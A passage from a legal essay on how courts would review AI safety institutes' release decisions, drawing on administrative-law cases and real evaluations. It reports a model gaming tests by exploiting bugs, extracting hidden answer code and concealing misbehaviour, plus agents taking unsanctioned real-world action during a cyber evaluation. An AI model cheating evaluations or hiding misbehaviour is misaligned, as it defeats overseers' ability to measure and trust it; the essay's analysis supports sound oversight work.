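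Claimants alleging bias have a better chance when they can point to a particular person. In *August Wolff v Commission* (2019), the European Medicines Agency had asked an employee of the German medicines authority to lead its assessment of a hormone cream while that authority was in litigation with the manufacturer over the same product. The Court of Justice annulled the resulting restrictions without proof that the assessor was personally biased. By the same reasoning, the Commission should not appoint an evaluator whose employer is suing the developer. The AI Act also requires outside experts appointed by the Commission under Article 92 to be independent of model providers.

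American courts are similarly strict about decision-makers who compete with the people they judge. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the Alabama Board of Optometry, whose members were optometrists in private practice, could not decide whether to revoke the licences of optometrists employed by a commercial chain, because the members stood to gain the chain's customers. But in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), which concerned a state medical board, the Court held that an agency may investigate a case and then decide it. The NSA director's role in both setting and applying the threshold would therefore not amount to unlawful bias without further evidence.

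Most developers will complain of bias only when they lose. If an institute is too lenient because it fears losing access, it harms competitors and the public, who may lack standing to sue. Rules that make evaluators declare their interests, or wait before assessing a former employer, would address that problem more reliably than litigation. California's new law on AI auditors imposes a 12-month wait in some cases.

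### The duty to give reasons

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but the exceptions now cover most decisions of this importance. In *ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords required the Home Secretary to tell prisoners serving life sentences why he had set their minimum terms, partly because they could not otherwise tell whether he had made a mistake. A developer barred from releasing its model could make the same argument. In the United States, the APA normally requires an agency to give brief grounds for refusing a written application. In the EU, both the treaties and Article 94 require reasons.

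The reasons must let the reader understand why the main arguments failed. In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, the High Court thought it was enough that a technically informed reader could follow NICE's guidance. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2010 because NICE had not adequately explained why it rejected an analysis of hip fractures that the European medicines regulator had accepted. An AI safety institute that departs from CAISI's assessment of the same model should expect to explain why.

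In the invented case, a letter containing only "six of ten runs, limit exceeded" would probably be inadequate if the developer had offered to release the model to selected customers or had disputed one of the successes. The institute would need to address those points, but it could do so without publishing its tasks. For example, it could explain that a second evaluator had read the disputed transcript and confirmed the result, and that the proposed customers could not reliably keep the model from others.

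## Reasonableness: what a rational decision must show

In reasonableness review, a court examines the logic and evidence behind a decision. A decision can be irrational even if the public body disclosed its evidence, heard the developer and gave reasons. English judges look for irrationality, American judges for "arbitrary and capricious" action, and EU judges for a manifest error of assessment.

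### The two English tests

The traditional English test comes from *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). A council had let a cinema open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under 15, and the owners challenged the condition as unreasonable. The Court of Appeal upheld the condition and held that judges could intervene only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Lord Greene's example was a council that dismissed a teacher for having red hair.

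Few claimants can meet that test. Cornerstone Barristers' *Resurgence of rationaility* (2025) quotes Lord Scarman's 1986 description of a minister whose guidance had consequences so absurd that he "must have taken leave of his senses".

Modern courts have added a more useful test. As the High Court explained in *The Law Society v. The Lord Chancellor* (2018), a claimant can show either that the outcome falls outside the range of reasonable decisions open to the body, or that the reasoning contains a demonstrable flaw. Examples of such a flaw are:

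- significant reliance on an irrelevant consideration;
- an important step in the reasoning that no evidence supports;
- a serious error of logic or method;
- a mistake about an uncontentious and verifiable fact that played a material part in the decision.

In the invented case, the developer would almost certainly fail if it challenged the outcome itself, because a reasonable institute could refuse a certificate to a model that broke into a simulated network in six of ten runs. The developer's chances depend on finding a flaw in how the institute reasoned from the test result to the refusal.

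### The legal aid estimate

The *Law Society* case shows how closely a court will examine a calculation. In England the state pays solicitors to defend people who cannot afford a lawyer, and in serious criminal cases the fee depends partly on the number of pages of prosecution evidence. In October 2017 the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for legal aid, lowered the cap on pages counted towards the fee from 10,000 to 6,000. He believed that a 2014 ruling called *Napper* had made officials count more electronic evidence, at a cost of about £33 million a year. The cut would save between £26 million and £36 million, roughly cancelling the increase.

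Officials had calculated the £33 million by comparing average case costs in two financial years, after adjusting for the number and type of cases. They attributed all of the remaining increase to *Napper*. They also compared the wrong years by mistake, so most of the period they examined came before the ruling.

Abigail Adams, an economist instructed by the Law Society, identified two more serious flaws. First, the officials had ignored the length of trials and the number of defendants. In 2012–13 a case with a trial of at least 40 days cost £50,164 on average, compared with £1,502 for other cases. The number of long trials for serious drug offences and high-value fraud almost doubled over the next three years. Second, they had ignored existing trends. The average cost of a trial had risen by 16% in the year before the period they studied, a rise that *Napper* could not have caused.

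The government's experts did not defend the calculation. The High Court held that no reasonable decision-maker could have relied on the £33 million figure, and it quashed the new fee rules. It also found the consultation unfair because the ministry had never disclosed the analysis.

By then, a government statistician had used a better method and estimated the effect of *Napper* at £27.8 million or £32.5 million. Adams, using her own method, found no statistically significant effect. The judges declined to choose between them. They held that the minister had relied on an unsound analysis, even if a sound one would have produced a similar figure.

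Judges can therefore review technical reasoning, but only for errors that are "incontrovertible" once explained, by an expert if necessary. If another qualified expert rationally disagrees, the challenge fails. The court also accepted that the ministry had some evidence for its general belief about *Napper*. The number of cases with at least 10,000 pages had tripled in two years, while the number with fewer than 6,000 had grown by 1%. These figures made the ministry's belief reasonable, though they did not prove it.

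An AI safety institute could easily repeat the officials' error about trends by blaming a newly released model for a rise in cyberattacks without checking whether attacks were already rising. A developer's expert could show that flaw without proving the model harmless.

### The duty to make enquiries

A decision can also be irrational because the body did not find out enough. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, although its predecessor had arranged to abolish them within months. The Education Secretary decided that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords held that he did not have a sufficient basis for that view. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information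 needed to answer it.

The body has wide discretion over how much to investigate. CLIC explains that a court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because further enquiries would have been sensible. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, an academic article, notes that lawyers call these rules the "Plantagenet principles". The name comes from a 2014 case in which distant relatives of King Richard III unsuccessfully objected that a minister had not consulted them about where to rebury the king.

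Claimants sometimes win. The Law Society sued again over criminal legal aid after an independent review recommended raising fees by at least 15% and the government gave solicitors a smaller increase. LexisNexis' *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2024) reports that the challenge succeeded on both *Tameside* and *Wednesbury* grounds. The Lord Chancellor had not properly examined whether the smaller increase would achieve the review's aims.

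Suppose the developer in the invented case tells the institute that the model found a password the testers had accidentally left in a file. If the institute refused to read the transcripts, it would probably breach the *Tameside* duty. But it would not have to run a hundred more tests just because a careful scientist would have wanted them.

### *State Farm* and American review

The leading American case began in 1977, when the government required new cars to have either airbags or seatbelts that fastened automatically. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected the requirement to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA concluded that it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in seatbelt use, and it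 revoked the requirement, which would have cost about $1 billion.

In the US Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the justices held the revocation arbitrary and capricious. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its decision is normally arbitrary if the agency:

1. relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
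2. entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
3. gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence; or
4. gave an explanation so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

NHTSA made the second mistake. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to consider requiring airbags, but the agency never discussed that option. All nine justices agreed on this point. Five also faulted its reasoning on belts, because a detachable belt keeps working automatically once someone reattaches it, so occasional users might well wear belts more.

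NHTSA also relied on "substantial uncertainty" about the benefits. The Court accepted that an agency may act on incomplete evidence, but held that merely citing uncertainty is not enough. The agency must explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more. The Court will still uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if it can reasonably discern how the agency reached it.

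It is unclear how many alternatives an agency must discuss. According to *Responding to Alternatives*, a law review article, American courts often invoke the duty to discuss alternatives but lack a consistent framework for applying it. A developer that formally proposed a narrower release would have a stronger claim to a response than one that first raised the idea during the lawsuit.

### Manifest error in EU law

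When an EU institution makes a complex technical assessment, the EU courts ask whether it made a manifest error, misused its powers or manifestly exceeded its discretion. An error is manifest if the evidence makes the institution's assessment implausible. The judges in *Law Society* quoted an earlier English ruling on EU law, which held that a mistake in a complex calculation can be manifest even if only an actuary would notice it.

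A recent case concerned titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys. In 2019 the Commission classified some of its powders as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. It followed the opinion of a scientific committee of the European Chemicals Agency, which had relied on a study of rats. The committee had to calculate how far the dust had overloaded the rats' lungs, because extreme overload would make the results unreliable. It used the density of separate particles. But the particles clump together, and clumps are less dense, so the same weight of dust takes up more room in a lung. The overload may therefore have been worse than the committee calculated.

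The General Court annulled the classification in 2022. Mondaq notes that an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended reversing that ruling. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment instead. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the committee had failed to consider all the factors relevant to judging the study, including the clumping. But the General Court had exceeded its role by deciding for itself whether the density value was appropriate, since that required a scientific assessment that judges may not make for the experts.

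If the Commission restricted an AI model because of tests run without its ordinary safeguards, the provider could argue that the Commission had ignored a relevant factor, namely those safeguards. The Commission would then have to explain why the results still mattered, perhaps because users had repeatedly bypassed the safeguards.

### How strict the three standards are

The English outcome test is the hardest for a claimant to meet. The English test of reasoning, *State Farm* and manifest error are closer to one another, and the £33 million estimate would probably have failed all three.

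American review is the strictest about explanations. A court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave when it made it, so the government's lawyers cannot supply better ones later. American review is also stricter than English review about alternatives, because an English judge would normally fault a body for overlooking an option only if the option was so obviously relevant that ignoring it was irrational. EU courts check strictly that the institution considered every relevant factor, but they leave the scientific evaluation of those factors to the institution, as the titanium dioxide ruling shows. In all three systems, strictness also varies with the subject and with the weight the judge gives to expert judgment.

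### Six of ten runs

The developer in the invented case could argue that the test was too small. A model with a true success rate of 50% would still succeed in six or more of ten runs about 38% of the time, but in 60 or more of a hundred runs only about 3% of the time. Six successes in ten are therefore weak evidence that the model's true success rate exceeds 50%.

The refusal is not necessarily irrational. The institute could argue that its limit applies to the score rather than the underlying rate, that each run is expensive, and that a model which often breaks into networks is dangerous whether its true rate is 45% or 70%. An English court would probably accept this reasoning, because experts could reasonably disagree about it. The refusal would be open to challenge if the institute claimed in its letter that the test had *proved* a success rate above half, because no expert could defend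 that claim.

### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

How evaluators score a test can matter more than how often they run it. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a person would need for them, rather than how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

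GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how METR treated those runs.

Suppose a statute forbids the release of models with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week, but lets the institute choose how to measure time horizons.

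| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Release |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No release |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | No release |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, so whether OpenAI can release it depends only on the scoring rule. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

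There is an argument for each rule. One reason to count the runs as failures is that a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do a week's work. But this may understate the model's ability, since it might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving the runs out avoids guessing, but METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting the runs as successes makes sense if the danger is that a model will reach its goal by any available means, since real computer networks also have bugs.

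A court would probably let the institute choose among these rules but would expect it to explain how its choice serves the statute. If Parliament wanted to stop models that can do long engineering projects unaided, the 270-hour figure would be poor evidence, because it includes tasks the model never did as instructed. The institute could not defend the 71-hour figure as a compromise either, because it comes from a smaller dataset and is not an average of the other two.

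The institute would also have to address METR's own conclusion that other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend pointed to a model not significantly beyond the state of the art. If the institute quoted the 270 hours and left this out, it could be accused of giving an explanation that ran counter to the evidence.

*Tameside* might require the institute to do more. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the institute could fix the bugs, clearly forbid the shortcuts and rerun the long tasks. It should also know that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Refusing the model on the existing figures would be hard to justify if a new test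 would take a fortnight and the release was months away, but a temporary refusal would be much easier to defend if the release was due the next day.

The institute might decide that the cheating itself makes the model unsafe, particularly since METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. That could be a rational ground for refusal if the statute allows it. But the institute should then state that reason directly, because converting dishonesty into hours of human work hides it.

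An institute can avoid much of this dispute by choosing its scoring rule before it sees the results. If it chose the rule afterwards and the rule put the model over the limit, it would look as if the institute had picked the rule to get that result.

### Restricting one model and not its rivals

A developer may accept that its model is dangerous but object that the authorities have left equally dangerous models on the market. American courts treat an unexplained difference of this kind as arbitrary. In *Bracco Diagnostics v. Shalala* (1997), the FDA regulated several companies' injections for improving ultrasound images as drugs but treated a competitor's very similar product as a medical device, which gave that company an easier route to approval. A federal judge in Washington held that the FDA could probably choose either category but had to treat the products alike, and temporarily stopped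 it from continuing to treat them differently.

The English rule on equal treatment is weaker. In *R (Gallaher Group) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), the competition authority had fined several tobacco companies and retailers. It mistakenly assured one company that it would benefit if others appealed successfully, and later repaid that company's fine. Two others, which had also settled without appealing, asked for the same. The UK Supreme Court held that English administrative law has no separate principle of equal treatment and requires only that a difference in treatment be rational. The authority's refusal was rational because it avoided repeating an expensive mistake.

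EU law does recognise equal treatment as a general principle. The Commission may not treat comparable situations differently without an objective justification.

A public body need not deal with every danger at once. In *Personal Watercraft Industry Association v. Department of Commerce* (1995), manufacturers challenged a rule that confined jet skis to certain zones of a marine sanctuary in California but left other boats alone. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule because the agency had evidence about jet skis in particular and could tackle that problem without solving every other one first. In *Arcelor* (2008), a steelmaker complained to the EU's Court of Justice that the EU's carbon trading scheme covered steel but left out chemicals and aluminium. The Court accepted a gradual start to a new and complex scheme, provided that the legislature had objective reasons for where it began and reviewed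 the scheme at reasonable intervals. In the *Law Society* case, the High Court accepted that a measure can be rational even if it catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones.

A safety body could rationally restrict one model first because it has tested only that model so far, because the model has far more users or weaker safeguards, or because its developer is about to publish the weights. The body's decision is easiest to defend if the restriction is temporary and the body has begun testing comparable models. Singling out one model is irrational when the body knows that its stated reason applies equally to a rival's model, but neither explains the difference in treatment nor plans to investigate.

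The METR figures show how a body could create a false difference between models by comparing scores measured in different ways. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours were roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. An institute could not restrict GPT-5.6 Sol because of its 270-hour score and clear Mythos on a score that counted cheating as failure. It would have to score both models by the same rule. It could still treat them differently because GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more, if that was its actual reason.

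The June 2026 directive against Anthropic would have been vulnerable on this ground if ordinary APA review had applied. Anthropic said other available models could do what had alarmed the government. Officials might have answered that Fable 5 was more capable overall, so a failure of its safeguards mattered more. They would have had to support that answer with evidence and show that it was their reason when they issued the directive.

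A developer that wins a case about unequal treatment may not gain much, because the body can correct the inequality by either lifting the restriction or extending it to the rival, and a court will usually leave that choice to the body.

### Does review reward paperwork?

Some critics argue that reasonableness review makes agencies focus on satisfying judges rather than preventing accidents. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued about 60 rulemaking notices on automatic restraints over roughly 14 years. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that hostile court rulings had pushed the agency away from setting safety standards and towards recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend but saved fewer lives. An AI institute with a few dozen engineers could have the same problem, since preparing for litigation would leave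 them less time to test models.

This kind of review has real drawbacks, but *State Farm* is an awkward example for the critics, because the Court set aside the *removal* of a safety rule. The year after the ruling, the government issued a new requirement for automatic crash protection, to begin in stages with 1987 models unless enough states made seatbelts compulsory. In the legal aid case, better drafting would not have fixed the £33 million estimate, because the arithmetic did not measure what the minister thought it measured. An evaluation with the same defect could clear a dangerous model as easily as it could block a safe one.

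A better version of the objection is that a cautious official learns to fear lawsuits only from developers. Developers have the money and standing to challenge refusals, while people at risk from a lax approval often have neither. State Farm could challenge a relaxation of safety rules because, as an insurer, it paid for car accidents. Companies that insure businesses against cyberattacks might one day bring similar challenges to AI approvals, but they would have to show that a particular approval was likely to cost them money.

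Courts also require less writing than the critics suggest. The document need not be perfect, and a body facing an emergency can give short reasons and add to its evidence before making the restriction permanent. METR took one paragraph to set out its three estimates, explain how it had treated the cheating runs and say why it trusted none of the results.

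## Deference to technical expertise

When experts could reasonably score a test in several ways, judges usually let the public body choose. Deference is the weight a court gives to a decision-maker's judgment because of its expertise, information or constitutional role. It is not a separate ground of review. A judge who defers still asks whether the reasoning was sound, but needs stronger evidence before concluding that it was not. No court appears to have decided how much deference an AI safety body deserves, so both sides in a dispute with a developer would have to argue from rulings on other subjects, such as nuclear waste, salmon and animal feed.

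### Why judges defer

The most familiar argument for deference is that experts know more than judges about technical subjects. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), by December 2025 the British AI Security Institute had spent two years testing leading models in areas including cyber security, biology and chemistry. Few judges could tell from the log of a simulated network attack whether the model had taken over the network.

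However, competence in one subject does not carry over to another. The law review article *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* distinguishes an agency's scientific competence from its experience in making policy. An institute's engineers may be very good at testing models without knowing how hospitals defend their networks or how much risk patients would accept.

The institute may also know less about a model than its developer does. A court can still defer to the institute, because the developer has a commercial interest in the answer and the relevant comparison is between the institute's competence and the court's. But if the developer's engineers have pointed to a specific fault in the test and the institute has not answered, its general expertise is a poor reason to ignore the fault. Government testers do make mistakes. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed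 on its blog that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Another argument for deference is that someone has to decide before the facts are known, the legislature gave that job to the safety body, and a judge cannot predict the future any better. This is persuasive for forecasts that nobody can check yet, such as what criminals will do with a new model, but much weaker for facts the body could check in an afternoon, such as whether a success recorded in the log was genuine.

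Judges also defer because officials are accountable. British ministers answer to Parliament for the AI Security Institute, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission. A statutory institute at arm's length from ministers would be less directly accountable, and a private laboratory would not be accountable to voters. Accountability is a reason to respect a choice about how much risk the public should bear, but it does not make a measurement more reliable.

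### American courts and the "frontiers of science"

The best-known American statement on judicial deference to scientific judgment comes from a dispute over nuclear waste. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the boards that license power plants to assume that certain long-lived wastes, once permanently buried, would release nothing into the environment. The commission conceded that water might reach the waste after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the boards should be allowed to weigh that uncertainty, and the D.C. Circuit agreed.

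The justices unanimously reversed that ruling in the US Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). Justice O'Connor gave three reasons:

- The commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose, and was not using it to choose a burial site or a disposal technology.
- It was one figure in a table that deliberately overstated other releases. The commission assumed, for example, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site.
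- The commission was making predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

Government lawyers often quote the last reason alone, but the Court gave it after finding that the commission had disclosed the major uncertainties and explained why they would not affect a licence. No one seriously disputed that the assumption was probably correct.

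Elliott (2021) objects that nobody has explained why issues at the frontiers of science need a special standard, when the Court had considered the ordinary standard appropriate three years earlier. The history of nuclear waste gives some support to this objection. In 1976 the commission suggested that research would resolve most of the uncertainties in the near future, but the United States still has no permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors.

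The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways produced an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages, but did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The D.C. Circuit set the approval aside partly for that reason. The US Supreme Court (2025) reversed, and told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about such a report if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, three on narrower grounds.

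An American institute would certainly cite this ruling, though the statute behind it was unusual. The National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to write a report but does not tell it what to decide. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) points out that the Court deferred because the statute is purely procedural. In the invented case, the institute's conclusion keeps a product off the market, so the developer could argue that the Court's instruction not to "micromanage" a report has little to do with such a decision.

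Deference also protects careless approvals. Glicksman (2025) warns in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the ruling in that case will help agencies that regard environmental protection as an obstacle to their main work. An agency told both to promote the American AI industry and to test the industry's models might be tempted to test superficially, and deference would then make its certificates hard to challenge.

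### Salmon in the Severn

Nigel Mott made his living trapping salmon in the Severn Estuary. To protect River Wye salmon, the Environment Agency cut his permitted catch from several hundred fish a year to 30 or fewer. The High Court thought the agency's scientific case for the limit was irrational, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2016). According to HCR Law's *R (Mott) v Environment Agency*, Lord Justice Beatson said that the judge had resorted to "an educated guess" on several technical matters and had gone beyond his proper role.

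Evidence was part of Mott's difficulty. In *R. (on the application of Mott) v Environment Agency*, Langley concludes from the case that courts should be careful about rejecting expert advice without independent expert evidence against it. A frontier developer could supply such evidence far more easily than a fisherman. Lord Justice Beatson also said that a public body must put its "cards upwards on the table", particularly in a technical case, so a body that wants a judge to trust its science has to explain it.

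Estates Gazette reports that later judges have described the principle as an "enhanced margin of appreciation" for scientific, technical and predictive assessments. The Court of Appeal described its limit in a 2019 case about an environmental permit, where the judges said they would intervene on clear evidence that the expertise had failed, such as "some conspicuous factual or scientific error" (quoted in Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on application of Natural England's nutrient neutrality guidance*).

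Mott still won part of his case. In *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2018), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the agency had breached his property rights by imposing such a severe limit without compensation. The agency's expertise about fish did not entitle it to deference on whether Mott should bear the whole cost of protecting them.

### Precaution in EU law

The EU courts closely check how an institution reaches a technical judgment, a practice that owes much to a 1991 ruling of the Court of Justice. Technische Universität München had imported an electron microscope from Japan and asked for an exemption from customs duty, which applied only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The Commission refused the exemption on the advice of a group of experts. The Court held the refusal invalid because the group lacked the necessary knowledge of chemistry, biology and geography,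 the university had no chance to explain its needs, and the reasons given were inadequate. It said that such safeguards matter all the more when an institution has wide discretion.

In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a Commission decision blocking Tetra Laval's purchase of Sidel. Tetra Laval dominated the market for drinks cartons, and Sidel was a leading maker of machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission had predicted that Tetra would use its power over carton customers to sell them Sidel's machines. The Court held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. The evidence must be especially convincing when a prediction depends on a long and uncertain chain of cause and effect.

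Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a danger before scientists have proved that it exists. The leading case is *Pfizer v Council* (2002). In 1998 EU ministers banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used to make farm animals grow faster, fearing that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, relied on the EU's own scientific committee, which had found no immediate risk to public health.

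The court now called the General Court upheld the ban, but held that ministers may not act on conjecture. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from experts who are competent, independent and open about their work. Ministers who depart from the experts' opinion must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court treated how much risk society should accept as a separate, political decision, because scientists have no democratic mandate to make it.

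Article 93 of the AI Act similarly requires a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission could act before an attack occurs, but a general fear of powerful models would not be enough.

### Four questions in one refusal

The institute in the hypothetical case decided four questions when it refused, and the argument for deference is different for each. The institute, however, wants the court to treat the refusal as a single expert judgment.

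| Question | In the invented case | Whose judgment deserves weight | What the court should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was measured? | Did the model really succeed in six of ten runs, and what does that show about its success rate? | The evaluators' | Accept reasonable choices of method but check for plain errors |
| What does the result imply about real-world danger? | Would the model help people attack real networks? | Evaluators' and security specialists' together | Check that the evidence supports each step |
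| How much danger is acceptable? | Why is the limit half? | The legislature's, or that of the body it chose | Respect the choice if that body made it openly and within the statute |
| What does the statute mean? | Is a network attack a "serious risk to public safety"? | The court's own | Decide for itself |

### What ten runs measure

The invented test resembles a real one. The AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model had completed the attack in three of ten runs. In May, it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of the model had done so in six of ten. If a statute had set the limit at half of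 runs, Anthropic could have released the earlier version but not the later one.

Neither result shows whether the model's true success rate is above or below 50%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. A model with a true rate of 26% would succeed six or more times in only 2.5% of ten-run tests, and a model with a true rate of 88% would succeed six or fewer times equally rarely. The interval for six successes therefore runs from 26% to 88%. The last two rows of this table are hypothetical.

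| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | Just under 50% to 70% |

With ten runs, the interval excludes 50% only if the model succeeds at most once or at least nine times. A model passes if it succeeds in five or fewer runs, so the test would wrongly pass a model with a true success rate of 60% about 37% of the time and wrongly fail one with a true rate of 40% about 17% of the time.

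Even the improvement from three to six could be luck. If nine successes were distributed at random over the 20 runs, the two versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The institute had other evidence that the later version was stronger, because that version also solved a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had failed to complete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some people underrated Mythos Preview because they were discussing tests of an early version. A certificate or refusal should therefore name the exact version.

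The small sample of ten runs would matter much less if the statute asked only whether a model "can" carry out an attack, because one genuine success proves that it can under those conditions. The evaluators would still have to read the transcripts to check that a success was genuine, since the institute found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, according to its *Blog*.

The intervals account only for chance variation between runs. They assume that the runs are independent and the test is sound, and they do not account for how long the evaluators let the model work. The institute reported in *More compute, more capability* that no model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An institute that stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no successes and cleared the model. MLex's *AI cyber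 risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that tests with small token budgets could distort decisions about releasing a model.

A court should defer to competent evaluators on the design of the simulated network, the token budget and the number of runs. It has no reason to defer on arithmetic, and a claim that six successes in ten runs proved that the true success rate was above half would be an obvious enough error to meet the English test. The institute could instead say that the result was uncertain and that it had refused the certificate as a precaution.

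### From a simulation to real danger

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network with no active defenders. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

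An attacker who wants to do harm with a released model has to get past its safeguards, gain access to a network, find the network's defences weak and cause damage before anyone intervenes. The test measures only part of this process. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre knows more about real intrusions, and the developer knows more about how often users get past the model's safeguards. An institute would deserve substantial deference on its overall prediction if it consulted both, but little if it relied on the test score alone.

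Under the *Tetra Laval* approach, the wording of the institute's conclusion would matter a good deal. The published evidence supports a finding that the model could take over a neglected office network, but not that it could shut down a major bank. A court could say so without substituting its opinion for the experts'.

The score can also understate the danger. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. For a criminal who can cheaply attack thousands of small companies, it may hardly matter whether the model's success rate is 30% or 60%. The rate matters more against a single well-guarded target, because the first failure may alert the defenders. Security specialists should decide which situation is more typical, and a judge should be slow to overrule them if they give reasons for their answer.

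### How much danger is acceptable

No experiment can show that a success rate of half is the right limit. A lower limit would keep more of the dangerous models off the market, but it would also deprive companies of tools for finding and repairing weaknesses in their own networks. The choice depends on how much society values safety from those models and access to those tools, and engineers have no special authority on that question, even if they can measure the success rate perfectly.

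Courts should still respect the choice if the statute gives it to the institute. In *Baltimore Gas*, Justice O'Connor wrote that Congress, the agencies it has empowered, the states and ultimately the public must resolve the basic policy questions about nuclear power. *Pfizer* divides responsibility in much the same way. Courts owe deference to the person or body with the legal mandate, so it would be weaker if a junior engineer had picked half because it was a round number and the institute's board had never discussed it.

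Officials have an incentive to present such choices as science. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, called this the "science charade" in a 1995 article on toxic chemicals. If an official says that the evidence requires a limit of half, judges may treat the limit as a technical finding and defer to it. They should ask for the actual reason, which might be that the institute would rather block three harmless models than let one dangerous one through. That is a legitimate policy if the statute allows it, and once it is stated, people who disagree can argue with ministers about it.

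### What the statute means

The court decides whether "public safety" includes the security of computer networks. English and EU judges have long decided the meaning of legislation themselves, and since *Loper Bright* American judges have done the same for the statutes that federal agencies administer.

The boundary between interpreting a statute and applying it is less clear. In *South Yorkshire Transport* (1993), the British competition authority could investigate a merger of bus companies only if it affected "a substantial part of the United Kingdom". The House of Lords decided what "substantial" meant in general, but held that the word was so imprecise that reasonable people could apply it differently to the same facts, so it accepted the authority's view that a region with about 3% of the population qualified. A court might likewise decide that a "serious" risk must involve more than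 inconvenience, then let the institute judge whether a particular model poses one.

American courts also distinguish questions of law from matters of agency discretion, and critics say they do so unpredictably. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court said that the meaning of a "detailed" report was a question of law, but left the amount of detail largely to the agency. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, objects that the Court could just as easily have decided the whole issue itself. Judges now give agencies no deference on law and a great deal on discretion, so how they classify an issue can decide the case.

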